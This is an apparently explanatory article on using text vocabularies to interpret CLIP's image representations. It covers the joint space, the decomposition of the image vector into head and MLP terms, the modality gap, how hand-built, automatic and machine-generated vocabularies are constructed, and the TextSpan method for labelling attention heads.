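# Text-described vocabularies for interpreting vision-language model representations

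## How words can describe an image representation

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text together. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP converts a photograph into a list of several hundred numbers and a sentence into another list of the same length. A photograph and a sentence that describes it get similar lists. People cannot read these numbers directly, but a researcher can compare a photograph's list with the lists for thousands of written descriptions and use the closest descriptions as labels. The same comparison works for what one part of the network contributes to the photograph's list. The set of descriptions is called the vocabulary. Researchers have compiled vocabularies by hand, extracted them from existing text and had language models write them. The choice of vocabulary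 matters because the method can only return descriptions that are in it.

### CLIP and its joint space

CLIP has two encoders, one network for images and one for text. Each outputs a vector, an ordered list of numbers (512 in one common version of CLIP, 768 in a larger one). One can picture the vector as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Both encoders map into the same space, called the joint space.

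Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. The training is contrastive, which means that it works by comparison within a batch. From N pairs (32,768 in their case) the encoders produce N image vectors and N text vectors. These allow N × N pairings, of which only N are real. Training adjusts both encoders so as to raise the cosine similarity of the real pairings and lower that of the others. For an image vector v and a text vector t,

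$$\cos(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|}$$

where the dot product v·t is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Nothing in this objective demands a complete account of the image. It rewards whatever helps to pick the right caption out of the batch.

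The same comparison can classify images without further training. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the sentences, and assigns the image to the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with it. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of images assigned to the correct class. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. To show the arithmetic with invented three-number vectors, let the vector for a photograph of a dog on a beach be (2, 1, 2).

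| Sentence | Text vector | Dot product with the image | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a dog | (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 0.89 |
| A photo of a beach | (1, −2, 2) | 4 | 0.44 |
| A photo of a violin | (−2, 2, 1) | 0 | 0.00 |

All four vectors have length 3, so each cosine is the dot product divided by 9, and "dog" has the highest. To get probabilities, CLIP first divides the cosines by a temperature, a number that fell to about 0.01 during training. At that temperature, a cosine 0.02 higher makes one class about seven times as probable as another. The ranking of the scores is therefore much more informative than their absolute size.

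The text vector also depends on wording. The template alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over bare class names, and averaging the vectors from 80 different templates added another 3.5. Bare words can also be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet uses "crane" for both the construction machine and the bird. A text vector corresponds to a particular string of words and only loosely to a concept, which matters when a method returns a single word as its finding.

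### The image vector as a sum

Comparing a whole image with a sentence requires only their final vectors. Describing a part of the image encoder requires knowing what that part contributes to the final vector, which the architecture makes fairly easy to determine. Most work on this uses versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced this design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* by applying a type of network from language processing to a sequence of image patches.

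The encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector. It adds another vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every image and whose final state becomes the output. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block contains several heads (16 in the large version of CLIP). Each head computes a set of weights over the patches and the class token, takes the weighted average of their vectors, transforms it linearly and passes the result to the class token. The MLP block processes one vector at a time and consists of many neurons. Each neuron has an activation, a single number that varies from image to image, which multiplies the neuron's fixed output vector.

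What matters here is that neither block replaces the class token's vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. This running total is the residual stream, and its final value is just the starting vector plus everything that the heads and MLPs have added. A last linear map P carries the total into the joint space, and a linear map of a sum is the sum of the maps. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, accordingly write the image vector as

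$$v = P z_0 + \sum_{\text{layers}}\sum_{\text{heads}} c_{l,h} + \sum_{\text{layers}} P m_l$$

where z₀ is the initial class token, m_l is what the MLP in layer l adds to it, and c_{l,h} is the head output: the vector that head h in layer l adds, after projection into the joint space. One can split a head output further by patch, and an MLP term by neuron.

Dot products also distribute over sums, so an image's score against a sentence is the sum of its parts' scores. Suppose that in the example above one head contributes (2, 2, 0) and everything else together contributes (0, −1, 2). The head scores 8 against "dog" and −2 against "beach", while the rest scores 0 and 6. The image's match with "dog" therefore comes from that head, and its match with "beach" comes from the other parts.

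Such figures have three limitations. First, a normalisation step just before the projection rescales the final vector by its standard deviation. Gandelsman and colleagues record this scale for each image and include it in P, so the terms still add up, but the size of each term depends to some extent on all the others. Second, the sum counts only direct contributions. If an early head supplies information that a later head passes on, the contribution is attributed to the later head. Third, contrastive training compared text only with the total, so expecting a single head's output to resemble a fitting sentence is an extrapolation that is consistent with the arithmetic but not guaranteed by it.

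Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation to find out which terms matter. They replaced a component's output with its average over many images, which kept its typical contribution but removed the differences between images, and measured how far zero-shot accuracy fell. They did this on three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Mean-ablating the direct contributions of all the MLPs at once lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.2% to 67.0% in the smallest model, from 75.3% to 74.1% in the middle one and from 78.0% to 76.3% in the largest. Mean-ablating the direct contributions of all attention layers except the last four changed accuracy little, but including those four reduced it drastically. This is why so much of the work on attention heads concerns the last four layers. Because both the averages and the accuracies come from ImageNet, a component that captures differences unrelated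 to ImageNet's classes would appear unimportant in this test.

### Directions, vocabularies and sparse decompositions

A direction is a vector with its length ignored. A text direction is the direction that the text encoder gives for a description, which can be anything from a single word to a sentence. A vocabulary is a fixed set of descriptions. Gandelsman and colleagues' main vocabulary has 3,498 sentences. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, use 15,000 words and two-word phrases.

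The simplest use of a vocabulary is to rank its entries by similarity. A sparse decomposition goes further and approximates a vector as a weighted sum of a few text directions:

$$v \approx w_1 t_1 + w_2 t_2 + \dots + w_n t_n, \quad \text{with most of the weights } w \text{ equal to zero.}$$

In the example, 0.89 × "dog" plus 0.44 × "beach" gives (2.22, 0.89, 1.78), whose cosine similarity with the original (2, 1, 2) is 0.99, so "violin" is not needed. With 15,000 text directions and only 512 dimensions, infinitely many combinations can reproduce a vector equally well. Requiring sparsity, meaning few entries, narrows these down to something a person can read.

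A vocabulary resembles the list of class labels in zero-shot classification, where one label is chosen for each image and the benchmark records the correct one. With a vocabulary, however, several entries may fit an image at once (its subject, its colours, the place, the style of the photograph), or none may fit, and there are usually no correct answers on record. If the right description is missing, the method returns the next best one, and the output doesn't show that this has happened.

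A vocabulary starts with names, which the text encoder converts into directions. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite vectors as sums of a few learned directions, works in the opposite order. It learns its directions from the data, and someone has to interpret them afterwards.

### Whether concepts add up

Bhalla and colleagues list four conditions under which sparse decomposition into words would work exactly: an image contains few concepts, CLIP encodes those concepts and not incidental detail, its vectors are linear in the concepts, and its image and text encoders give the same vector for the same content. They do not claim that these conditions hold in practice. Every technique that describes an image encoder in words relies on some version of the last two. Concepts have to combine roughly by addition, and image vectors have to be comparable with text vectors.

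To check additivity, they placed one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right, encoded the composite and each image separately, and solved for the two weights with which the separate vectors best rebuild the joint one. For text, they appended one caption to another. On three image datasets the weights were between 0.42 and 0.48, so the composite lies near the average of its parts. The weights give little information about how well the rebuilt vector matches the actual one. The cosine similarity between the two measures this, and it was about 0.76 for images and 0.88 for captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human captions. A cosine of 0.76 is an angle of about 40 degrees. The squared cosine is the share of the joint vector's squared length that lies along the rebuilt one, which is 58% for images and 77% for text.

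In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) report scores that help judge whether 0.76 is high. They pasted objects onto unrelated backgrounds to make 300,000 composites, and compared each composite's vector with the sum of the vectors for its object and background. CLIP scored 0.79 to 0.82, and SigLIP 2, a later model with the same two-encoder design, scored about 0.9. Encoders trained without captions still scored 0.63 to 0.75. Some additivity therefore seems to come with any competent image encoder, and training with text adds to it. For text, CLIP scored 0.87 to 0.91, while BERT, a language model whose word vectors depend heavily on context, scored 0.79.

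A harder test compares trained networks with untrained ones. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) used artificial scenes with two objects. They estimated a vector for each object by averaging over all scenes that contain it, then rebuilt every scene as a sum of two such vectors. These sums worked reasonably well, accounting for 75% of the variance in CLIP's image vectors and 90% in its text vectors, compared with 47% for untrained encoders. Sums of separate vectors for single properties, such as a colour or a shape, worked less well. They accounted for 30% of the variance in image vectors, and reached 71% only when the property vectors could also depend on the object's position in the scene.

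A list of single words is limited in principle because it doesn't record which properties belong to the same object. A red cube beside a blue sphere and a blue cube beside a red sphere have the same four properties, so a plain sum of properties cannot distinguish them. CLIP's image vectors do contain this difference. After Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh subtracted the property vectors, a simple classifier trained on the remainder still identified the objects with 85% accuracy, down from 96%. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) also found limits to additivity across a wider range of models in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. Sums of one vector per concept explained roughly 40 to 60% of the relevant variance in CLIP, SigLIP and the image-only DINO models, compared with 12 to 42% for random baselines. Word lists are therefore informative,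 but they don't capture the whole content of a vector.

### The modality gap

The other assumption, that image and text vectors are comparable, holds less well. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed that CLIP's image vectors occupy one region of the joint space and its text vectors another, so a photograph and its caption do not end up close together. They called this separation the modality gap and measured it as the difference between the average image vector and the average text vector, after scaling every vector to length 1. Over 5,000 COCO images and their captions, the distance between the two averages was 0.82, where the maximum possible distance between two points is 2.

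Image vectors and text vectors each occupy a narrow cone. Bhalla and colleagues found that two images, or two captions, typically have a clearly positive cosine similarity whatever they show, while similarities between images and captions cluster closer to zero. This creates two problems for describing images. First, some descriptions score higher regardless of the image. If m is the average image vector, the score of an image v against a description t is m·t + (v − m)·t, and the first term varies between descriptions but not between images. Second, a sparse decomposition that allows only positive weights can't exactly reproduce an image vector, because adding vectors from the text cone gives another vector in that cone, and the image vectors lie outside it. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the image and text averages before decomposing, as described in the discussion of single images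 below.

Researchers still disagree about why the gap exists. Liang and colleagues trace it to the start of training, when two encoders with different random weights already produce two separate cones of vectors. The contrastive objective then preserves the distance between them. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, a 2025 analysis, lists other proposed causes, including insufficient training and an information bias in the training data. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), Mager, Nassar and Hansen gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on two altered versions of the same handwritten digits, so that neither the data nor the initial weights could separate them. At a temperature of 0.01, the value that CLIP reaches, the two sets of vectors overlapped at first but separated almost immediately.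 The contrastive objective can evidently produce a gap without the differences between pictures and language, though those differences may well widen the gap in CLIP.

Retraining with a different objective can shrink the gap, and Mager and colleagues report better zero-shot accuracy when they do so. However, retraining produces a different model, so it is little help to someone who wants to describe an existing one. Another option is to move the vectors together after training, but the 2025 analysis cites two attempts that reported a possible loss of performance on later tasks.

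## The kinds of vocabulary and how each is built

Researchers describing an existing CLIP model must work with its existing vectors, including their modality gap, but can choose the vocabulary. Published vocabularies range from a few hundred entries to more than a million and differ in how their entries are selected.

In a hand-built vocabulary, people choose the entries or decide which words to group under one entry. In an automatic vocabulary, a rule such as word frequency extracts the entries from existing text. In a machine-generated vocabulary, a language model writes the entries in response to a prompt. People also choose the rule and write the prompt, so all three kinds depend on human judgement. A word may be missing from a hand-built vocabulary because nobody thought of it, from an automatic one because it was too rare in the source text, or from a machine-generated one because the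 model did not generate it.

### Hand-built vocabularies

Lists compiled by people are older than CLIP. Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) names a neuron by comparing the image regions that activate it with regions that people have labelled. The method needed a purpose-made collection, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset (Broden), in which most images have pixel-level labels. The vocabulary was the set of Broden labels, so adding an entry meant finding and annotating images that show it.

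The labelled concept sets of early concept bottleneck models also take a lot of work to build. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores an image on a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Training the early models required images that annotators had marked for every concept. For CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, annotators recorded which of 312 human-defined attributes each photograph shows and how confident they were. Yan, Wang and colleagues object in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* that such lists need in-depth analysis and intensive annotation for each task, which becomes impractical as the number of classes and subject areas grows.

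CLIP makes most annotation unnecessary, because the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and that of the phrase "short beak" replaces an annotator's label. Researchers then need only the concept names, which they can borrow from projects with other aims.

*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) takes its vocabulary for video from Ego4D, a collection of about 3,600 hours of everyday activities filmed from the wearer's point of view. A subset called EgoClip pairs 3.8 million short clips with captions written by people. The official taxonomy groups related verbs and nouns from these captions into 700 concepts. "Brush", "clean", "dust", "mop", "sanitize" and "scrub" all fall under "clean". The list is hand-built because, although the words came from captions, people decided which of them count as the same concept.

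*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) uses a far larger resource, ConceptNet 5.5, to name directions in CLIP's weights. ConceptNet is a graph of general knowledge whose nodes are words and phrases in many languages, 1.35 million of them by the paper's count. Its compilers combined statements from volunteers with material extracted from dictionaries and other reference works. The method selects entries such as "barren trees in winter", "red telephone" and "comedy duos". Gentile and colleagues also tried WordNet, an English lexical database compiled by lexicographers, which supplies 153,000 concepts, but they prefer ConceptNet because it covers rare concepts and fine variations of meaning, keeps unsafe terms and isn't limited to English.

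### Automatic vocabularies

The simplest way to build a vocabulary is to take the most frequent words in a language. As a baseline, Gandelsman and colleagues used the 3,498 most common English words by their counts in Google's Trillion Word Corpus. They chose this number to match the size of their main vocabulary. Selecting by frequency does not favour words for visible things. The most common words in written English include "the" and "of", and Gandelsman and colleagues mention no step for removing them.

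Bhalla and colleagues instead counted words in captions, which at least accompany pictures. Their source is LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images and captions from the web. (In discussing limitations, they name the larger LAION-5B instead.) The recipe for the vocabulary of SpLiCE, their method, has five parts:

1. Remove captions that are not safe for work.
2. Count the single words and two-word phrases in the rest.
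3. Prune the list so that no two entries have text vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9.
4. Drop a two-word phrase if its vector has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average of the vectors for its two words.
5. Keep the 10,000 most frequent words and the 5,000 most frequent phrases.

The rule about phrases relies on CLIP's text vectors being roughly additive. If the vector for "silver car" were close to the average of the vectors for "silver" and "car", a decomposition could rebuild it from the two words, and the phrase would add nothing. "Birthday party", one of the entries that Bhalla and colleagues cite, presumably stays in the vocabulary because its vector can't be closely rebuilt from those for "birthday" and "party".

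A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees, but part of this similarity comes from the component that all vectors in the text cone share. If this component made up half of each vector's squared length, two entries with a cosine of 0.9 would have a cosine of only 0.8 after it was removed. Bhalla and colleagues do not say whether they applied the threshold before or after subtracting the average text vector. If they applied it before, the filter also removes pairs whose cosine would be below 0.9 after the subtraction.

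Bhalla and colleagues made their vocabulary large because they wanted it to cover every concept that CLIP could have learned. Another reason for its size is that opposites need their own entries, because the decompositions allow only positive weights. A negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. They found that CLIP does not give a word and its antonym opposite vectors, even when the antonym is clear.

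Bhalla and colleagues argue for mining captions mainly because it imposes few assumptions from outside curators, whether human experts or language models. The user can then examine data "through the lens of CLIP", including the model's biases and mistakes. This is a fair point against a list made for one task, since someone who lists attributes of birds has already decided that beaks matter. But some assumptions remain, because caption frequency depends on what people on the web choose to write beside a picture. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that LAION has its own biases and may miss concepts that CLIP encodes. LAION-400M's pairs of images and captions were also filtered with CLIP, so a model from the same family as the one under study had already influenced which captions were available to count.

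A model can also write the captions. The vocabulary that Peirone and colleagues use for still images comes from EXPLAIN-R, a 2025 method by Hoang-Xuan and colleagues. The captioning model BLIP-2 wrote ten captions for each ImageNet image, and a rule then removed words that were too rare or too common, leaving 18,490 concepts. Peirone and colleagues repeated the procedure on EgoClip, using BLIP-2 to caption eight frames from each clip, which took about 3,000 GPU hours. They kept lemmas (dictionary forms of words) that occur in at least three captions but in no more than 10% of all captions, which left 10,990 concepts. The upper limit removes words like "a", but it would also remove words for things that really do appear in a tenth of the clips.

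For their own method, they built a list more simply from EgoClip's human captions. It has 2,139 entries, the most frequent quarter of the verbs and nouns, without any grouping. This list is automatic because a frequency rule chose the entries, although it draws on the same captions as the hand-built list of 700.

A rule can also produce a deliberately uninformative vocabulary for use as a control. Yan and colleagues joined one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary, producing entries such as "boy champagne" and "eight centered lobby heads". For a list with meaning but little variety, they put one to three random colours in front of "wings". Gandelsman and colleagues used 3,498 random vectors from a Gaussian distribution instead of words, and Bhalla and colleagues did the same with 15,000. Bhalla and colleagues also trained sets of 15,000 unnamed directions to reconstruct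 COCO's images or captions as well as possible, which shows how much worse a vocabulary reconstructs them when it is limited to words.

### Machine-generated vocabularies

Gandelsman and colleagues generated their main vocabulary with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They asked it for image characteristics, one at a time, each general enough to fit images from a wide range of categories. They also asked for broad coverage without repetition, short titles without explanations, and no entries that joined two concepts with "and" or "or", and they included six sample phrases in the prompt. After some follow-up requests, the list had 3,498 entries, such as "A semicircular arch", "Image with six subjects" and "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea".

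Two of the six sample phrases, "Wildlife in their natural habitat" and "An image with cold green tones", appear word for word among the descriptions the method selected for attention heads, so a small part of this machine-generated vocabulary is the researchers' own wording. The list also seems to have had little proofreading, since another selected description reads "Intrica wood carvingte".

Their second prompt was class-specific, and they ran it for each ImageNet class name. They asked for 40 characteristics that hold for almost all images of the class, without using the class name. The prompt included phrases to complete about features such as texture, geographical location, artistic style, colour palette, camera angle and season. Forty characteristics for each of 1,000 classes would make 40,000 entries. The resulting list had 28,767 unique entries, about eight times as many as the general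 list.

Most machine-generated vocabularies are class-specific in this way because they come from research on concept bottlenecks, where the classes are known in advance. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Das and colleagues asked GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses (the broader categories it belongs to). They used the same two worked examples for every dataset to show GPT-3 what the answers should look like, so a new dataset required no further input from the user.

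The answers made a large and noisy pool, which Oikarinen and colleagues then filtered. Like Bhalla and colleagues, they removed any concept with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to one already in the set. Later work that reuses the recipe gives details of further filters:

- *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026), which uses GPT-4, discards concepts longer than 30 characters, concepts too similar to a class label, and concepts that no image in the dataset activates strongly.
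- *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies the recipe to chest X-rays with GPT-4o and allows 50 characters. It measures similarity with a version of CLIP trained on medical images. A concept goes if its cosine similarity with a class label or another concept exceeds 0.9, or if its highest similarity with any training image is below 0.2.

Filtering out concepts that restate a class label makes sense in a concept bottleneck, because such a concept would give the right prediction without explaining it. Filtering out concepts that are absent from the images requires knowing which images the vocabulary will describe, so a general-purpose vocabulary can't use this filter.

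Yan and colleagues asked GPT-3 which visual features help distinguish a class in a photo. For datasets whose classes fall into groups, such as CIFAR-100 with its five classes per superclass, they also named all the classes in a group in one prompt and asked what distinguishes them from one another. Their entries for birds include "sloping forehead" and "distinctive white throat". LaBo, an earlier method they compare against, uses 50 concepts per class by default, or 10,000 for CUB's 200 species.

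Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023) built a vocabulary for naming neurons by asking GPT-3 nearly the same question about the classes of ImageNet and of Places365, a collection of scenes (*Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*). They mention no filter against descriptions that restate the class. For a neuron that matters to the class "guacamole", for example, the selected description is "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado", which is practically a definition of guacamole.

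A machine-generated vocabulary for a whole domain can be much shorter. Peirone and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for an exhaustive list of concepts that could plausibly appear in videos of human activities, and got 414. The list was incomplete, since EgoClip's captions supply five times as many concepts even with three quarters of their verbs and nouns excluded.

The usual argument for such lists is that they save labour. Zhao and colleagues stress that their approach needs no human intervention or prior knowledge, and add that a fixed vocabulary makes the explanations less random. Peirone and colleagues point out that their prompt assumed little about the videos. Yan and colleagues regard language models as implicit knowledge bases that people can query in ordinary language, but caution that these models condense the web noisily and were not optimised for visual recognition. When a language model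 lists the features of a bird species, it draws on what people have written about that species, and a given set of photographs may not show those features. Its answers can also vary from run to run. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) checks for this by running the complete generation procedure five times on CIFAR-100 and comparing how far the resulting sets overlap in meaning.

### Cases that fit more than one definition

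| Vocabulary | Kind | Source of the entries | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB attributes | Hand-built | People's list of bird features | 312 |
| Ego4D taxonomy | Hand-built | Words from human captions, in groups made by people | 700 |
| WordNet | Hand-built | Lexicographers | 153,000 |
| ConceptNet 5.5 | Hand-built, with extraction | Volunteers and reference works | 1.35 million |
| EgoClip words | Automatic | Human captions of video clips | 2,139 |
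| Common English words | Automatic | Word counts from a general corpus | 3,498 |
| SpLiCE | Automatic | Web captions | 15,000 |
| ImageNet caption concepts | Automatic | Captions written by BLIP-2 | 18,490 |
| Human-activity concepts | Machine-generated | GPT-5.4 | 414 |
| General sentences | Machine-generated | GPT-3.5 | 3,498 |
| Class-specific sentences | Machine-generated | GPT-3.5 | 28,767 |

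Some of these vocabularies don't fit neatly into their category. A language model wrote nearly all of the 3,498 general sentences, so the list is machine-generated, but people steered it. Gandelsman and colleagues report that they asked ChatGPT for more examples of patterns they had found "in the initial result", such as more colours and more letters. The "initial result" could mean the first list of sentences, in which case they were only filling it out, or a first set of descriptions for attention heads, in which case they were adapting the vocabulary to what they had begun to find. The difference matters because they later report colours and letters among the roles of particular heads, and a head can only receive five descriptions of the form "A photo with the letter V" if the vocabulary contains enough of them.

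The 18,490 ImageNet concepts were extracted automatically by a rule, but from captions written by a model, BLIP-2. Unlike ChatGPT, BLIP-2 was describing particular images and was not instructed to produce a vocabulary. Its words are tied to actual photographs, but the vocabulary will lack whatever BLIP-2 tends to omit when describing them. The argument about outside assumptions applies only in part, because the frequency rule adds few assumptions but the captioning model is as much an outside influence as GPT-3.5.

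ConceptNet is the hardest to classify because some of its entries come from volunteers and others from programs that processed dictionaries. Calling it hand-built is reasonable, but nobody chose its entries with pictures in mind. A list of that size presumably contains many abstract terms that no photograph could show, and in this respect it is more like the list of common English words than like the bird attributes.

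### Choices that every vocabulary involves

Anyone building a vocabulary must decide how long its descriptions can be. A sentence can state how many people are in a picture or where it was taken, and is closer in form to the captions CLIP was trained on. But Gentile and colleagues object that short image descriptions tend to summarise whole scenes and miss the finer attributes that single directions in the weights often encode. Bhalla and colleagues chose one or two words because they wanted basic units that could be combined into descriptions. That limit excludes many ImageNet class names, such as "red-breasted merganser" and "American Staffordshire terrier", so they also tested a version with the class names added. Designers of concept bottlenecks remove class names for a good reason, but omitting them would leave a gap in a vocabulary meant to cover everything CLIP encodes.

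The purpose of the vocabulary also determines how general it should be. A task-specific list covers its own area in more detail but includes nothing outside it. A method given only bird attributes will describe a neuron that responds to car wheels in terms of feathers and beaks. Bhalla and colleagues wanted a vocabulary that would be useful regardless of the dataset, and they suggest that users with specialized needs add their own entries.

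In a bottleneck, every concept has a weight in the classifier, and Yan and colleagues note that nobody can realistically check thousands of them by hand. They therefore train a small set of vectors to separate the classes while keeping these vectors close to the distribution of CLIP's text vectors, then replace each one with the nearest attribute from GPT-3. For CUB, they use as few as 32 attributes. The vocabulary can be much longer when it is used to describe a head or an image, because the reader sees only the selected entries.

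A long list may still be largely redundant, and Peirone and colleagues use a standard piece of linear algebra to measure this. They put the text vectors of their 2,139 words into a matrix and compute its singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, whose squares show how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. The number of words to keep is the smallest k for which

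$$\frac{s_1^2+\dots+s_k^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}\ \ge\ \tau$$

where τ is the share to preserve. They then choose actual words one by one, each time taking the word whose vector has the largest part not yet covered by the words already chosen. With τ = 0.9 they keep 343 words, and with τ = 0.5 only 79. The procedure uses no images, so a word can survive because its vector is unusual even if nothing in the videos corresponds to it.

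Researchers disagree about synonyms. Peirone and colleagues warn that they make many entries match an image at once, but Gentile and colleagues criticise the 0.9 filter for discarding distinctions such as that between "cherry red" and "scarlet red", which may be what a direction encodes. Much overlap remains in practice. When Peirone and colleagues sorted a 15,000-entry vocabulary from LAION captions into 120 clusters by similarity, one cluster contained "kitchen", "kitchen design", "small kitchen" and "kitchen pantry", and another contained "staring", "gazing" and "observing".

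Grouping by hand is a stronger measure than filtering, because it merges words that people regard as equivalent whether or not CLIP gives them similar vectors. It also requires choosing what text to give the encoder for each group. If the encoder receives only the group's name, a clip of someone mopping has to match "clean", which can also be an adjective describing a spotless kitchen.

The last choice is whether to include unsafe terms. Bhalla and colleagues removed unsafe captions, as is common practice. Gentile and colleagues consider this a serious fault in an interpretation tool, because CLIP encodes nudity and violence, and researchers cannot name the directions that encode them using a vocabulary that lacks the words. They say the general sentences were explicitly filtered too, but Gandelsman and colleagues describe no such step. It seems more likely that ChatGPT wrote no unsafe entries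 when asked for generic characteristics of photographs.

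## Choosing descriptions for a part of the model

A vocabulary supplies only candidate descriptions, so to describe a component, a researcher also needs a vector that represents it and a rule for choosing the few entries that fit. An attention head is hard to represent with one vector because it adds a different vector for every image. Averaging these vectors doesn't help, because it removes the differences between images.

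TextSpan describes how a head's outputs vary across many images. Later work by the same group reduces the effect of each neuron to a single direction. SITH, introduced in *From Weights to Concepts*, describes directions in a head's weights rather than its outputs.

### TextSpan

Gandelsman and colleagues look for the text directions along which a head's outputs differ most from image to image. If the outputs spread out along the direction for "red", the head adds much more redness to some images than to others, so it plausibly carries information about colour. TextSpan builds a list of such descriptions one at a time:

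1. Run a large set of images through the encoder and record the head output for each.
2. Encode every description in the vocabulary, and keep only the part of each text vector that lies in the space the head's outputs span.
3. For each description, take the dot product with every head output and compute the variance of these numbers over the images.
4. Pick the description with the highest variance.
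5. Subtract from every head output, and from every text vector, its component along the picked direction.
6. Return to step 3 until the list has the desired length.

The aim is to maximise the explained variance of the chosen set 𝒯,

$$V(\mathcal T)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}(c_k-\bar c)\right\|^2$$

where c_k is the head output for image k, c̄ is the average output over all K images, and Proj keeps the part of a vector that some weighted sum of the chosen texts can reproduce. Without the restriction to a vocabulary, this would be principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the best perpendicular directions exactly but gives them no names. With the restriction, no exact formula exists. There are about 10¹³⁰ ways to choose 60 entries from 3,498, so TextSpan takes the best next entry each time and never revisits a choice.

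To illustrate the steps, suppose a head's outputs for four images, after subtracting their average, are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the vocabulary has three entries.

| Description | Text vector | Dot products with the outputs | Variance | Text vector after removing "red" | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 3, −3, 0, 0 | 4.5 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| red apple | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.4, −2.4, 0.6, −0.6 | 3.06 | (0, 0.6) | 0.18 |
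| round | (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |

TextSpan picks "red" first. Removing that direction sets the first number of every vector to zero, so the outputs become (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). "Round" then has the highest score, 0.5 against 0.18.

If "round" is deleted from the vocabulary, "red" still comes first, but the second pick is "red apple", the only entry with anything left once the "red" direction is removed. What remains of its vector is roundness. Someone who reads the list "red, red apple" would conclude that the head recognises apples, although its outputs vary only in colour and shape. The explained variance does not reveal this mistake, because "red" and "red apple" span the same plane as "red" and "round", so either pair explains the full variance of 5. Each description after the first stands only for what it adds to the ones above it, which is hard for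 a reader to keep in mind by the thirtieth entry.

In this example, once "red" is removed, "red apple" and "round" point in exactly the same direction, so adding either would raise the explained variance by the same amount. TextSpan picks "round" because it compares raw dot products, which are larger for text vectors that have lost less of their length. The rule therefore favours entries that share little with earlier picks, which here gives the better label.

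Variance is the same for opposite directions, so the image with output (−3, 0) counts towards "red" as much as the one with (3, 0). The head may be separating red images from blue ones or from images with no strong colour, and we can't tell which from the word "red" alone.

Gandelsman and colleagues applied TextSpan to all 64 heads in the last four layers (20 to 23, counting from zero) of the large version of CLIP, using their general sentences.

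| Head | Some of its first five descriptions | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | "A semicircular arch", "An oval", "A sphere" | Shapes |
| Layer 21, head 9 | "Image with a purple color", "Image with a orange color" | Colours |
| Layer 23, head 10 | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3" | Counting |
| Layer 20, head 2 | "Image of a police car", "Picture taken in Laos", "Desert sandstorm" | None evident |

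A person still has to summarise each list as a role. The counting head's list mixes groups of people with pictures of numerals, so "counting" is an interpretation, and "numbers" would fit about as well. Gandelsman and colleagues offer several explanations for lists like the last one: the head may not correspond to any coherent property, the vocabulary may lack the right description, or the head may have a clear role only in combination with others. The list alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and in the example above a missing word produced a list that looked coherent.

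To test whether the descriptions cover what the heads contribute, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each head's output with its projection onto the span of that head's descriptions. They also mean-ablated the MLPs and all earlier attention layers. With 60 descriptions per head, ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Mean-ablating the MLPs caused part of this loss.

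The result is weaker evidence for the words than it seems. A head's output contains 768 numbers, but the matrix through which each head writes has a rank of only 64, as Gentile and colleagues note. Apart from small correction terms, all of a head's outputs therefore lie in a 64-dimensional space. Any sixty independent directions in that space span nearly all of it, whatever words they correspond to, so projecting onto them changes the outputs little. Shorter lists and comparisons with random vectors, which later sections discuss, are better tests of whether the words' meaning matters.

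### Neurons and their second-order effects

TextSpan works for late attention heads because their direct contributions vary from image to image. Neurons' direct contributions are nearly constant, so there is little variation to describe. A neuron's indirect effect, measured by changing its activation and letting the change pass through the rest of the network, is also misleading because many neurons encode the same concept, and when one changes, others compensate.

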